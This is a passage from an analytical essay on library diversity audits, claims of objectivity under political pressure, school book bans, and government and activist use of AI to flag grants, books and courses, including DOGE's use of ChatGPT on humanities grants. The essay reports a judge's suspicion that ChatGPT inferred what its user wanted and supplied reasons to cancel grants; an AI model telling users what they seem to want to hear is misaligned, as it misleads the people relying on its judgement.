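Doubts about the tools don't stop librarians from using them. In Library Journal's article on the audits, Christina Fuller-Gregory warned that bias could also appear in technology, but reported that librarians still saw a quick picture of their collections as "a win". In the survey, 64 respondents (82%) thought the audits were effective at producing evidence for stakeholders, such as boards and local officials. If the same 90 or so people answered both this question and the one about trust, at least ten of them trusted a vendor's audit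 less than their colleagues' work but still thought it would be effective as evidence for stakeholders.

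## Why is a claim of objectivity worth more under political pressure?

A librarian who doubts an audit may still want to show it to the library's board. Board members who suspect the librarian of pushing an agenda have little reason to accept the librarian's opinion of the collection, but they may accept a figure that doesn't seem to depend on it. Historians have found the same situation in other professions, and one of the most detailed cases concerns American engineers who built dams.

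### Rules in place of judgement

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the term "mechanical objectivity" for an ideal that spread among scientists in the nineteenth century. Their book *Objectivity* (2007) describes how Arthur Worthington, a British physicist, spent years drawing the splashes made by falling drops. His drawings were symmetrical, but when he photographed splashes in the 1890s, he saw that real ones were lopsided and that he had been tidying them up. Earlier naturalists would have seen little wrong with that, because they thought an expert should find the perfect form behind imperfect examples. Worthington gave up his symmetrical splashes and published the irregular ones.

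Mechanical objectivity requires even people with skilled judgement to hold it back, which can make the result worse. A photograph of one odd specimen may be less useful to a student than a drawing by someone who has seen hundreds. Many twentieth-century scientists returned to trained judgement.

The historian Theodore Porter (1996) argued in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that professions adopt fixed rules when outsiders, or their own colleagues, distrust their judgement. Scientists in a small, secure field rely on skill and trust each other to use it. The fields that insist on explicit rules are usually weaker or "politically exposed", as many social sciences are. Porter compares statistical tests to tax accounting. Nobody has found a formula for a just tax bill, but if the government asked people to pay what they thought fair, most would use their hardships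 to justify paying less. If it let experts decide what each person owed, people would soon suspect them of favouritism. So a country ends up with a detailed tax code, which requires little trust.

### The engineers and the Kings River

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds river works such as dams, levees and canals. For a long time it decided fairly informally which ones were worth building. The members of Congress who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts, so they seldom looked closely at its figures.

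In 1936 Congress passed a law that let the Corps build a flood-control project only if it had found that the benefits would exceed the costs. Within a few years Congress wrote similar rules for navigation and irrigation. The laws of this period also brought far more money for water projects, and the money attracted opponents.

Private electricity companies objected to public power dams, which they saw as "creeping socialism". Railway companies objected to canals, which took their freight. Both sent people to congressional hearings to attack the Corps's figures. The utilities said the engineers had ignored how demand for electricity varies over the day. The railways asked how the Corps had estimated future traffic and what interest rate it had assumed.

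The interest rate alone can decide whether a project passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings $4 million in benefits a year for 50 years. At an interest rate of 3%, those benefits are worth about $103 million today, so the dam passes. At 4%, they are worth about $86 million, so it doesn't.

The companies won few of these battles, but the Corps had to explain its methods in more and more detail, and its engineers found it harder to defend a project by appealing to their knowledge of rivers.

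Conflict inside the government did more damage. The Corps handled floods and navigation, while the Interior Department's Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the dry West. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or flood control. But the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. By 1940 the process was out of control, and the open political fight lasted more than a decade.

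Officials concluded that they could avoid more fights like this only if every agency measured costs and benefits the same way. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, oversaw the move to uniform methods. The agencies increasingly hired academic economists to apply these methods, and the engineers gave up much of their independence in the process.

Distrust did not create the idea behind the rule. According to Porter, people had since at least the seventeenth century defended public works by saying they would repay their cost, and the law of 1936 came before the worst of the fighting. The opponents turned a loose requirement into a detailed one. It also mattered that they argued in the law's own terms. The railways said that the Corps had got the benefits wrong, not that benefits were irrelevant, and better rules can at least narrow a disagreement of that kind.

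Critics on the left often say that cost-benefit analysis lets economists take over decisions that belong to voters. Porter partly agrees, since officials did adopt these methods to limit public debate. But he thinks the economists' power rests on "a presumption of impotence", meaning that people involve them in decisions because they expect them only to apply the rules. An economist who seems creative loses that trust.

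### Auditing as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power was more sceptical about what such checks achieve. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he described how British governments from the 1980s onwards extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often checked whether an organisation had a system for monitoring itself, which is easier than checking whether it did its work well. Organisations then produced more of what auditors could check, such as targets and written procedures. A clean audit reassured outsiders even if they learned little from it, and after a scandal they usually called for more audits.

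Power meant that going through an audit can reassure people more or less regardless of its findings, not that audits are fake.

If library audits resemble the Corps's calculations, we would expect critics to attack the numbers, and vendors and libraries to respond by making the rules more explicit and uniform. If they are closer to Power's rituals, few people will examine the method, and the audit will matter mainly because the library can say it has done one.

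### Audits as a defence

Some librarians use audits to answer critics. An interviewee from a small city in Indiana told Walsh and colleagues that one aim of the library's audit was to prove "we're not that crazy", meaning that its collection was much like those of other libraries. Walsh and colleagues also quote a librarian who told a newspaper, after an audit, that "our collections aren't what they think they are", referring to the critics. They place this librarian in New York, but the newspaper they cite, the Democrat-Herald, covers Albany in Oregon, so the librarian probably worked there.

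Both librarians relied on a comparison, the one in Indiana with other libraries and the one in Albany with the critics' own beliefs. A resident who believes that public libraries everywhere lean to the left will take an average score as confirmation. Comparison with other libraries can also hurt a library that scores well above the average. Baker County's overall score, one point above the average, would support the Indiana librarian's argument, but its teen score, nine points above, would support the critics'.

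An audit is therefore most useful with people who somewhat distrust the librarian but would accept the count. It adds little for people who already trust the library, and it won't persuade those who reject the categories. Elected board members may often be in the middle group, because they have to answer to both sides.

The survey results fit this use of audits, but they also fit other explanations. Vendors' audits were considered effective as evidence for stakeholders by 82% of respondents, and effective at giving quick results on a large scale by 90%. The percentages imply that about 78 people answered each question. If they were the same people, at least 56 of them saw both advantages. Respondents were asked what the audits were good at, and a library may not use a tool for everything it is good at.

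Convenience is probably the main reason libraries buy audits. Nine of the 14 interviewees cited saving time or convenience as a major attraction, and one said there was "no way" staff could have checked even part of the collection by hand. Of the 40 respondents whose libraries had used a commercial audit, 24 said they chose it because they already dealt with the vendor. That explains why a library went to a company instead of counting the books itself, but not why it wanted a count.

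Many libraries also want an audit for its original purpose, deciding what to buy. The public library in Sherwood, Oregon, set aside money to fill the gaps its audit identified and bought 300 new titles. The City of Sherwood's *Library Collection Diversity Audit* traces the project to the library's strategic plan and collection policy. Purchases like these are also evidence that audits can change what a library does and aren't purely ritual.

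The timing also makes a purely defensive explanation harder to accept. When Baker & Taylor launched its tool in 2021, large-scale campaigns against library books were only beginning, yet Publishers Weekly reported that the company was already promising to help libraries communicate the diversity of their collections to "stakeholders". After the protests of 2020, the stakeholders that vendors had in mind may well have been people who thought libraries had too few books about minorities. If so, libraries first wanted the figures to satisfy these critics and later found them useful against the campaigners.

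This is consistent with Porter's account. He writes that one doesn't need distrust to explain why accountants use numbers, since "where there is money there are bound to be numbers". Distrust explains why they may use so little else. Libraries likewise had ordinary reasons to count, and political pressure gave the count a second use.

A stronger test would compare libraries that have faced many complaints with similar ones that have faced few, and see which are more likely to buy an audit. Nobody seems to have done this. The libraries with many complaints could turn out to be less likely to buy one, because an audit report can also give opponents a list of the books they object to.

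### A record year for school book bans

The pressure has grown since Walsh and colleagues closed their survey. The free-expression group PEN America counted 11,982 book bans in American public schools in the 2025–26 school year, affecting 7,370 different works. That is the highest total since it began counting in 2021, according to Associated Press journalist Hillel Italie (2026), in *PEN America*. More than 4,500 of the works, including *Jane Eyre*, were new to the list.

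The previous two totals were 10,046 and then 6,870, as reported in WBHM's *PEN America warns of rise in books ‘systematically removed from school libraries’*, so the latest total is about three-quarters higher than the year before. Most of the bans are in Texas, which has more than 8,000, compared with fewer than 4,000 in the rest of the country, according to Texas Public Radio's *PEN America reports record school book bans* (2026).

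The size of the problem depends on a definition here too. PEN America counts even a school's temporary removal of a book as a ban, while the American Library Association counts only permanent removals. The association's latest annual figure was about 5,600. PEN America's figures also cover schools, while the audits in Walsh and colleagues' study were in public libraries, which have their own boards and legal position. Public libraries have come under pressure as well. Walsh and colleagues mention well over 100 bills aimed at libraries in 2024, including one in Georgia that threatened librarians with a $5,000 fine or jail for distributing material harmful to minors.

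On 1 December 2026 EdTrust, an education advocacy group, published *Representational Balance in Books*, a guide by William Rodick for librarians facing censorship. EdTrust says that librarians can use it to evaluate books, build inclusive collections and "defend professional decisions". Like a vendor's audit, the guide is meant to help librarians both buy books and defend their choices. But EdTrust openly wants more inclusive collections, so a critic who rejects that aim may not accept an evaluation that follows its guide.

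Schools may give little weight to any kind of evidence when they remove books. According to School Library Journal's *PEN America Releases Latest Public Schools Book Ban Report*, only 4% of the bans in 2021–22 had gone through the recommended process for reviewing a challenged book. In 2024–25, schools removed large numbers of books because boards, administrators and teachers were afraid of breaking the law. Utah and South Carolina have also created ways for the state itself to ban a title, and a school can't keep a title banned this way by proving that the rest of its library is balanced.

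### Has an audit ever settled a dispute?

The best record of an audit in such a dispute comes from Vinton, an Iowa town of fewer than 5,000 people, where the local news site Vinton Today published the main statements in full. In March 2022 a resident, Brooke Kruckenberg, told the library board that she saw an "LGBTQ agenda" in the library's book displays and staff. She said she wasn't asking the library to remove any books, but she wanted it to match every displayed book about becoming transgender with one about God creating people as male or female, and to announce in advance which books staff would read at storytime. Another resident, Deb Hesson, repeated both requests in April.

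The library's director, Renee Greenlee, replied with a diversity audit she had done herself using Library of Congress headings. Of the library's 5,779 children's items, seven had a heading for gay, transgender or LGBT subjects, and 173 were about Christian life. Sixteen were about Jewish life, five were about Muslim life, and none were about Buddhists, Hindus or atheists.

This was a good answer to any suggestion that LGBTQ books dominated the children's section. Even if the headings had missed four such books for every one they found, the total would have been 35, or 0.6% of the collection. The comparison with Christian books was weaker, because 142 of the 173 were about Christian holidays, and a picture book about Christmas may have little to do with religion. Kruckenberg and Hesson had also asked mainly about displays, and a count of the whole collection doesn't show which books the staff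 displayed.

The board discussed a tally of the books again in May, and the results may not have been what Greenlee wanted. According to Vinton Today, the tally counted zero children's books that discussed "the heterosexual lifestyle." Cataloguers rarely give a book a heading because its characters include a mother and a father, so a search of headings will find a few books about gay parents and none about straight ones. Someone who took those numbers literally could conclude that the library was biased against heterosexuals. One board member thought instead that the library might have too many Christian books, and suggested removing some and adding other books.

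The board rejected both requests over concerns about censorship, not because of the count. It considered the request about displays to be censorship and feared that publishing the storytime books would lead to it. Greenlee resigned in May, citing book challenges and harassment, according to The Hill's *Library temporarily closes after resignations over LGBTQ+ book challenges*. In July, with the director's post vacant for the third time in two years, the library closed for more than a week.

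No published case seems to show audit figures changing the outcome of a book challenge. This is only weak evidence that they never have, because a resident who sees the figures and decides not to complain leaves no record. But it is probably rare, because most challenges are about particular books. The title schools removed most often in 2025–26 was *Sold*, McCormick's novel about a girl sold into sexual slavery in India. The library's overall score doesn't help a board decide whether teenagers should be able to borrow *Sold*.

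Vinton also differs from the Kings River because the two sides had no shared standard for a count to meet, so neither could have won by counting more carefully. On the Kings River, the railways and the Corps agreed that a project's benefits should exceed its costs, so they could argue about the sums. In Vinton, Kruckenberg wanted the displays to have equal numbers of books on each side of a question. Greenlee answered with numbers, but she also told the board that a library has no obligation to match its materials to the percentages of groups in the town, and that doing so would bias the collection.

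Library audits also have not developed as the Corps's methods did. No body like the Bureau of the Budget has made vendors use the same categories, and most vendors keep their detailed rules private. Critics have mostly objected to the books and to the aim of diversity, and have put little pressure on vendors to explain their methods. In this respect, an audit that a library shows to its critics is closer to Power's ritual than to the Corps's later calculations.

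### Have libraries and vendors dropped the word "diversity"?

The main vendors whose current offers are public have not withdrawn their audits. In March 2026 OverDrive was still offering libraries free *Diversity Audits* and advising them to make audits part of their annual goals. In late August it was making the same offer to schools, and collectionHQ was still selling its "DEI Analysis" under that name. LibraryIQ had expanded its "IQ Diversity" tool in July, which is better evidence of continued demand than the other offers, since those may be old pages left online.

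Some of the newer marketing uses different words. In June 2026, collectionHQ launched the "Community-Driven Collections Program" with Ingram and Growing Libraries. The announcement describes gaps in "collection alignment" and "underserved audiences", and the word "diverse" appears only in Ingram's standard description of itself. The programme is a new service, not a renamed audit. It is too early to tell whether the companies chose the words for political reasons, since librarians have long complained that vendors' audits ignore their communities.

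The new wording does come with a different benchmark, because the programme starts from household data and so uses the local population rather than a vendor's list of neglected groups. This is easier to defend to a sceptical board, since few people object to a library serving its own town. But like any benchmark based on population, it could justify buying fewer books about minorities in a town where few of them live.

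There seems to be no public record of libraries that have renamed or dropped their diversity audits since 2025, and a library that stops doing them has little reason to announce it. Some academic institutions have described their diversity projects in other terms or scrapped them, while others have continued under restrictions. *Assessing Academic Library Collections for Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* (2026), a review of a book with the same title, describes the work at the University of West Florida. Melissa Gonzalez wrote that her library there had to operate within "the confines of restrictive state statutes". Florida banned diversity initiatives in its public colleges in 2023.

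Even if someone found that fewer libraries were doing audits, politics might not be the reason. Publishers Weekly reported in late 2025 that library suppliers were taking on new clients after Baker & Taylor collapsed, and some of its former customers may have lost an audit along with their supplier. The federal government also tried to dismantle the agency that had helped pay for a free tool. To find out why libraries had stopped, researchers would need to ask them, as Walsh and colleagues did when they studied why libraries began doing audits.

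### What a profession gives up

In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that the figures in a company's accounts were never enough by themselves and could mislead. They saw accountancy as an art of interpretation and thought the public would do better to rely on an accountant's professional judgement. Regulators wanted standard categories that investors would trust. The accountants largely lost, and set up their own standards board so that the government wouldn't dictate every rule. Porter points out that legal accounts can still be misleading, and auditors usually don't say whether the company is in good shape.

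Porter regards this as a sign of weakness. To him, members of an elite profession can use their discretion in matters of public interest, and a profession that can defend itself only by showing that it followed the rules has lost its elite standing. He told the developer Adam Florin, in an interview for the magazine Triple Canopy, that many experts had accepted a "straitjacket" of inflexible rules because outsiders were criticising them, and that if left alone they would have made adjustments and exceptions.

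Librarians choose books mostly by judgment. A librarian may buy three novels by local Mandan writers and skip a bestseller for reasons that a score doesn't measure. If the library has told its board that its collection is sound because its score is average, the board can reasonably ask it to keep the score average. The librarian then has to justify buying the novels, and any teen collection like Baker County's.

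Greenlee tried to keep both kinds of authority in Vinton, defending the collection with a count and storytime by appealing to her staff's training. "Storytime is an art," she wrote, and librarians had to be free to change books depending on the children in the room. Even the board member who favoured announcing topics in advance saw it as a way to attract more families, not as a check on the staff. But a critic who had just heard the director use a count to settle the question about the collection could fairly ask why she wouldn't let anyone check storytime.

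Rules also benefit people who aren't in charge. Porter told Florin that following impersonal rules "enforces a kind of equality", because nobody gets special treatment. He gave the example of a welfare system in which officials hand out money according to their own sense of who needs it. Even if they mean well, they may help people like themselves, while anyone they see as different does badly.

A conservative resident of Vinton might have felt like an outsider of this kind. Greenlee's predecessor, Janette McMahon, told a newspaper that when residents asked why the library didn't have more books about Donald Trump, she answered that there weren't "quality books" about him. She said that staff relied on reviews, and she may have been right about the books available, but a resident who distrusted her had no way to check. A published rule, such as buying any political biography with two good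 reviews in named journals, would have limited her discretion and given the resident a standard to hold her to.

A vendor's audit is a poor way to make this trade, because much of the discretion moves to the vendor. Something similar happened when academic economists took over calculations from the Corps's engineers. Hawaii's librarians fought such a change in the late 1990s, after the state librarian signed a large contract for Baker & Taylor to choose their books. Opponents said that the company's centralised choices failed Native Hawaiian communities, and one compared the contract to "putting Safeway in charge of the school lunch program". An audit moves less discretion, since the library still decides what to buy. But Walsh and colleagues worry that libraries relying on vendors' analyses will lose the staff and skills to judge their own collections. Ingram's score relies on lists made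 by 11 librarians, and a resident who disagrees with their choices can't question them at a board meeting.

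## What happens when the same methods serve opposite political aims?

In March 2025 two US government employees began sorting humanities grants in much the same way that a vendor sorts library books. Working from short descriptions and a list of words, they used software to apply a category to more than a thousand projects. They flagged projects about Native Americans so that the government could stop paying for them, whereas a vendor flags books on the same subject so that libraries can buy them.

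### How ChatGPT sorted the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and documentaries. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and environmental justice, and to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable.

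Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, then took over. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging humanities projects. Scholars and authors later sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon set out the emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

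Before he first met the NEH's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words on a list he called "Detection Codes". The list included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". He put the grants he disliked under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these labels were subjective.

For each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable", he then gave ChatGPT the description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond "factually" in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation.

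The words "at all" make even a slight connection to DEI enough for a "Yes". Most humanities projects are about some group of people or try to reach the public, so most of them relate to DEI a little. Fox didn't define DEI, and he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood the term. Putting the answer before the explanation matters too, because a language model writes from left to right. Unless it works through the question first, it produces "Yes" before any reason, and the explanation then has to fit that answer.

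ChatGPT linked all of these projects to DEI:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason, shortened |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a whale skeleton | Creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | Helps people understand Roman history and law |
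| Digital copies of old Boston Pops concert broadcasts | Shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced city officials |
| A reading group for philosophy and literature in Texas | Develops critical thinking |

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. That is possible, since language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but the question's low bar could by itself explain many of these answers. Asking an opposite question about the same descriptions, such as whether the project relates at all to America's founding traditions, would help test this. If ChatGPT answered yes to both questions about the Roman laws project, its answers would reflect the wording of the questions more than the content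 of the project.

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a case in which he had disagreed with an answer and spared the grant. He and Cavanaugh read only the short descriptions, not the applications. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April he asked Fox to keep the grants whose stated reason showed no DEI component, and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the request. Most of the cancellation notices went out over the next two days, with McDonald's name at the bottom.

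DOGE listed about 1,477 Biden-era grants for cancellation and spared about 40, so it cancelled roughly 97% of them. It had marked 1,057 as DEI and cancelled the rest anyway. McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". This suggests that ChatGPT did less sorting than the spreadsheets imply. For many grants, it mainly supplied a reason for cancellations that DOGE was likely to make anyway.

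### What Fox counted as a group

Some of the projects did fit a common understanding of DEI, such as a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. Asked how he decided what concerned a minority, Fox replied that it was anything "[i]nherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". Taken literally, that covers all of the humanities. But DOGE kept grants for projects on Victorian poets, British philosophers, a German theologian, an Italian composer and the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson, and kept none for projects on Indigenous Americans.

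Fox seems to have treated Jewish women as an identity group but British philosophers as just philosophers. The vendors' headline scores rest on a similar unstated assumption about which people count as diverse, even though the vendors and Fox had opposite aims.

A mistaken label does much more harm in Fox's version. A library audit that wrongly counts a cookbook as Middle Eastern Interest raises a percentage slightly, whereas a museum lost its grant when ChatGPT wrongly counted the whale skeleton.

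### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. The cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing people for their viewpoints and their perceived link to the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by singling out projects by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. DOGE also had no legal power to cancel NEH grants.

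The government said it had been carrying out the president's orders and reducing spending. When a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether he regretted that people had lost income, he answered that cutting the federal deficit from $2 trillion to near zero was more important, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). These are ordinary aims for an elected government, and McMahon accepted that a new administration may choose different priorities for future grants.

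Its lawyers also suggested, as McMahon read their argument, that any bias in the labels came from ChatGPT, not the government. She rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". Her reasoning would apply to any institution that cites its use of software as evidence that nobody chose the result.

She also held that it did not matter whether the labels were right. Many were absurd, and better software could have saved the whaling museum's grant. But the legal wrong was that DOGE cancelled grants because it thought they expressed a view it disliked, so the cancellations would have been just as illegal if ChatGPT had identified every DEI project perfectly.

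McMahon did not require the NEH to be neutral about diversity. The agency's governing law directs it to support work on minority and tribal cultures and to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. A conservative could fairly object that this value judgement favours one side, but Congress made it openly and can change it. The Supreme Court has let Congress fund some activities and not others, such as family planning but not abortion. DOGE had no such law supporting its test, which conflicted with the NEH's governing law.

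The NEH could have favoured left-wing projects for years, and DOGE could have been restoring the balance, as a defender of the cuts might argue. Showing this would require comparing successful applications with rejected ones of similar quality. DOGE never looked at any applications, and the government did not claim that the cancelled projects lacked merit.

The principle McMahon applied is fairly even-handed. The cases she cited include Supreme Court victories for a Christian student magazine that a state university had refused to fund, and for a web designer who objected to making websites for same-sex weddings. If a future government cancelled grants because they criticised DEI, it would face the same objection.

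DOGE's process failed all three tests of neutrality. Fox asked ChatGPT the same question about every grant he gave it, but the final lists were inconsistent. McDonald couldn't explain why DOGE had kept a project to add 200 entries to an encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling projects related to inclusiveness. The labels "Craziest" and "Bad" are value judgements, and the purpose of the process was to remove one side's work.

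McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and banned it from enforcing them, but she did not order it to pay the money immediately. The scholars' associations have their own appeal over the closing of NEH offices and programmes, a claim McMahon had dismissed earlier. The federal appeals court in New York was due to hear the appeal on 29 May 2026, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the groups that sued.

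### Science grants and the Supreme Court

Politicians were searching science grants for keywords before DOGE existed. In October 2024, Republican staff working for Senator Ted Cruz reported that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had spent more than $2 billion on nearly 3,500 grants that they said promoted DEI or left-wing ideas. Cruz wanted the foundation to spend its money on science instead of advocacy. After he released the list of grants in February 2025, the news organisation ProPublica found that it included a study of how mint plants evolved. The study's description used the word "diversify" about plants and mentioned that the project would support a young female scientist.

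A biologist can hardly avoid the word "diversity". A rule that flags it is consistent because it treats every applicant alike, but it also flags facts about plants as if they were policies about people. Flagging the mention of the young scientist is less clearly a mistake. The NSF encouraged applicants to support women in science, so a critic of that policy could reasonably want to know which grants mentioned it. The keyword search couldn't distinguish these mentions from the botanical ones.

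Researchers at the University of California sued after the NSF, the NEH and other agencies ended their grants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment. McMahon quoted the court's view that the government seemed to have aimed at "the suppression of speech that views DEI, DEIA, and environmental justice favorably" (the A in DEIA stands for accessibility).

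On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal, as The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether it was correct, and other appeals courts don't have to follow it. The ruling was also preliminary, because it dealt with what the researchers were likely to prove.

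News reports differ on how much money is involved. Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) gives $150 million, and LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) gives roughly $1 billion. LAist refers to several lower court decisions, so its figure may cover more grants.

### A list of 2,266 books

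Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, has threatened to reduce funding for any school district whose libraries hold any of 2,266 listed books. Eric Stroshane criticised the list in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, an October 2026 post on the American Library Association's blog, writing that it came from a Christian nationalist organisation and that AI produced most of it. He says state and local governments are increasingly using AI to find books they consider "inappropriate", "vulgar" or "dirty".

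Many parents want schools to keep sexually explicit books away from young children, but a school library may hold thousands of books, and nobody has time to read them all. Software could help by picking out books for a person to read. It is much harder to justify threatening a district's budget because of such a list before anybody there has opened the books.

Stroshane mainly argues that a chatbot's answer depends on the values in the prompt. If a district's prompt refers to a religious group's rating scale, the answer will reflect that group's beliefs. To demonstrate this, he asked ChatGPT to "[s]ummarize the educational merits" of books on the Texas list, including *Let's Talk About It*, a sex education guide in comic form, and *Crank*, Ellen Hopkins's novel in verse about a girl addicted to methamphetamine. ChatGPT described the merits of each. Stroshane concluded that a prompt based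 on "an objective legal standard" produces "a one-for-one rebuttal" of the claim that these books don't belong in school libraries.

Stroshane's demonstration supports his main argument but not this conclusion. A request to summarise a book's merits presupposes that it has some. ChatGPT would probably find educational merits in almost any book if asked, so its answers don't show whether a book belongs in a school. Stroshane has shown that the same chatbot will make a case for or against a book, depending on the request. That is a good argument against the claim that the Texas list is objective because a computer made it, but it applies equally to his own list of merits.

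The last two prompts in this table are invented, to show what other wordings would do.

| Prompt | Answer that it discourages |
|---|---|
| Does this project relate at all to DEI? | "No", for most work about people |
| Summarise this book's educational merits | "It has none" |
| List the reasons why this book is unsuitable for children | "It is suitable" |
| Does this book meet the district's written criteria? Give the evidence for and against | Neither answer |

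The fourth prompt isn't free of values, because somebody wrote the district's criteria. But both sides can read those criteria, and the software can return either answer. A proper test would ask that question about books on the Texas list and similar books that aren't on it, and repeat it several times to see whether the answers change. It would also give the model the full text, because a chatbot that relies on reviews and publicity may be repeating what other people have said about a famous controversial book.

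The legal standard Stroshane relies on is less settled than he suggests. He takes it from *Island Trees v. Pico*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about a school board that had removed books from its libraries. Four justices said that a board may remove books for being educationally unsuitable but not because it dislikes their ideas. No opinion on that question won a majority. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that readers can't challenge a public library's removal of books by claiming a right to receive information. That case concerned a county library, not a school, but it makes it hard to call the standard objective in Texas.

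Stroshane's practical advice is better than his demonstration. If AI finds no evidence of a book's educational value, he wants a committee of teachers and librarians who have the full text to decide, and he wants them to err towards keeping books available. A parent worried about explicit material might prefer to err towards removing them. Both could still accept the committee, which would address the worst fault of the Fox process, that nobody reviewed the software's answers.

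### Searching university courses and school boards

Public universities in Texas have begun using AI to examine their courses. In November 2025 the governing board of the Texas A&M University System barred courses from advocating "race or gender ideology" without a campus president's approval. Supporters of rules like this want professors to teach a subject without promoting a position on it, which many people on the left would also say they want.

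Meanwhile, the system had been testing an AI tool that searches course documents. The Texas Tribune reported that a senior official asked the tool how many courses at one campus discussed feminism and got a different number each time she changed the wording slightly. She told colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier questions or they needed to refine their requests.

The tool therefore lacked even the consistency of a library vendor's keyword rule. A language model can recognise a course on feminism that never uses the word, but that flexibility also means small changes in the request can alter the count.

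The board restricted courses that *advocate* an ideology, but the official asked which courses *discuss* feminism. A history course on how women won the vote discusses feminism, and so might a course taught by a professor who thinks feminism has done great harm. The board could use a count of such courses to decide where to look, but not to determine whether anyone had broken the rule.

According to the same newspaper, administrators at Texas State University gave professors a prompt for finding language in their course descriptions that suggested advocacy and producing alternatives. The prompt at least addresses the right question, whether a course involves advocacy. But a professor can teach the same course under a blander description, so the review may change the catalogue more than what students are taught.

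Activists can search public documents too. Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, has a scanner for school board agendas, and a progressive group could use the same idea to watch for proposals to remove books. Such a scanner is one-sided, but that matters less than it did with the grants, because its user is openly a campaign group and a flagged item leads to someone attending a meeting. The board would still have to vote in public before anyone lost a book or a grant.

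### Does 96% accuracy show that a curriculum is biased?

The Curricular Review Council offers universities an audit of what their students read. Its page *Curriculum Analysis* lists questions from both sides of American politics, such as whether people of colour are underrepresented in the curriculum, whether conservative thinkers are rarely assigned, and whether courses teach contentious issues in one-sided ways. The Council says it assesses the curriculum as a whole and doesn't focus on individual professors. It argues that universities should know what they teach before they set requirements or decide whom to hire.

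The council's software, Syllabus Lens, uses AI to extract authors' names and book titles from syllabi. The council has run it on 146,000 syllabi from three public universities and checked it against 100 hand-annotated syllabi. The council reports that the software identified authors' names with 96% accuracy and found 96% of the titles.

Those are good results, and the remaining errors are probably tolerable for many purposes. Suppose a course assigns a controversial book and a critic's reply. If the software finds the book but misses the reply 4% of the time, it will make about one such course in 25 look one-sided. The errors would matter more if they were concentrated in certain kinds of reading, such as articles that a syllabus lists only as a link.

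But the 96% doesn't apply to the further steps needed for a finding of bias. Someone has to decide which authors are conservative, how many of them a fair curriculum would include, and whether a shortfall is due to bias or something else.

Suppose software lists 1,000 assigned authors without error, and two researchers use that list to measure the share who are conservative. One counts only authors who described themselves as conservative and finds 40, or 4%. The other also counts economists who favoured free markets and older writers whom conservatives admire, and finds 120, or 12%. Only the second count would include the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, whom American conservatives have long admired but who wrote an essay called "Why I Am Not a Conservative".

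The second step needs a benchmark. The council could compare the conservative share with the share of Americans who call themselves conservative, the share of authors in each subject who do, or an even split between two sides. The gap would depend on the benchmark, as it does for a library. An even split also assumes that an issue has two sides of equal merit. That is reasonable for abortion but not for the shape of the Earth, and people disagree about which issues are contentious.

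Even if both sides agreed that a gap existed, they would still have to interpret it. A syllabus with few conservative authors might mean that the professor avoids them, that the field has produced few, or that the course is about something else. Reading lists also don't show how a professor teaches. A professor may assign Marx to criticise him, or teach a one-sided class from a syllabus with writers from both sides.

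The council's data records which works appear together in a course, so a researcher could check how often professors assign a disputed book without any of its critics. That is better evidence of one-sided teaching than a count of conservative authors. Somebody would still have to list the critics, but others could inspect the list and argue about it.

The same purchase can also improve a library's results in both an audit of viewpoints and an audit of identities. Thomas Sowell is a Black economist whom conservatives often recommend. Ingram's audit counts authors as well as subjects, so a library that bought more of Sowell's books could raise both its Black Interest score and its share of conservative authors. This could please both a librarian who wanted more Black writers and a resident who wanted more conservative ones.

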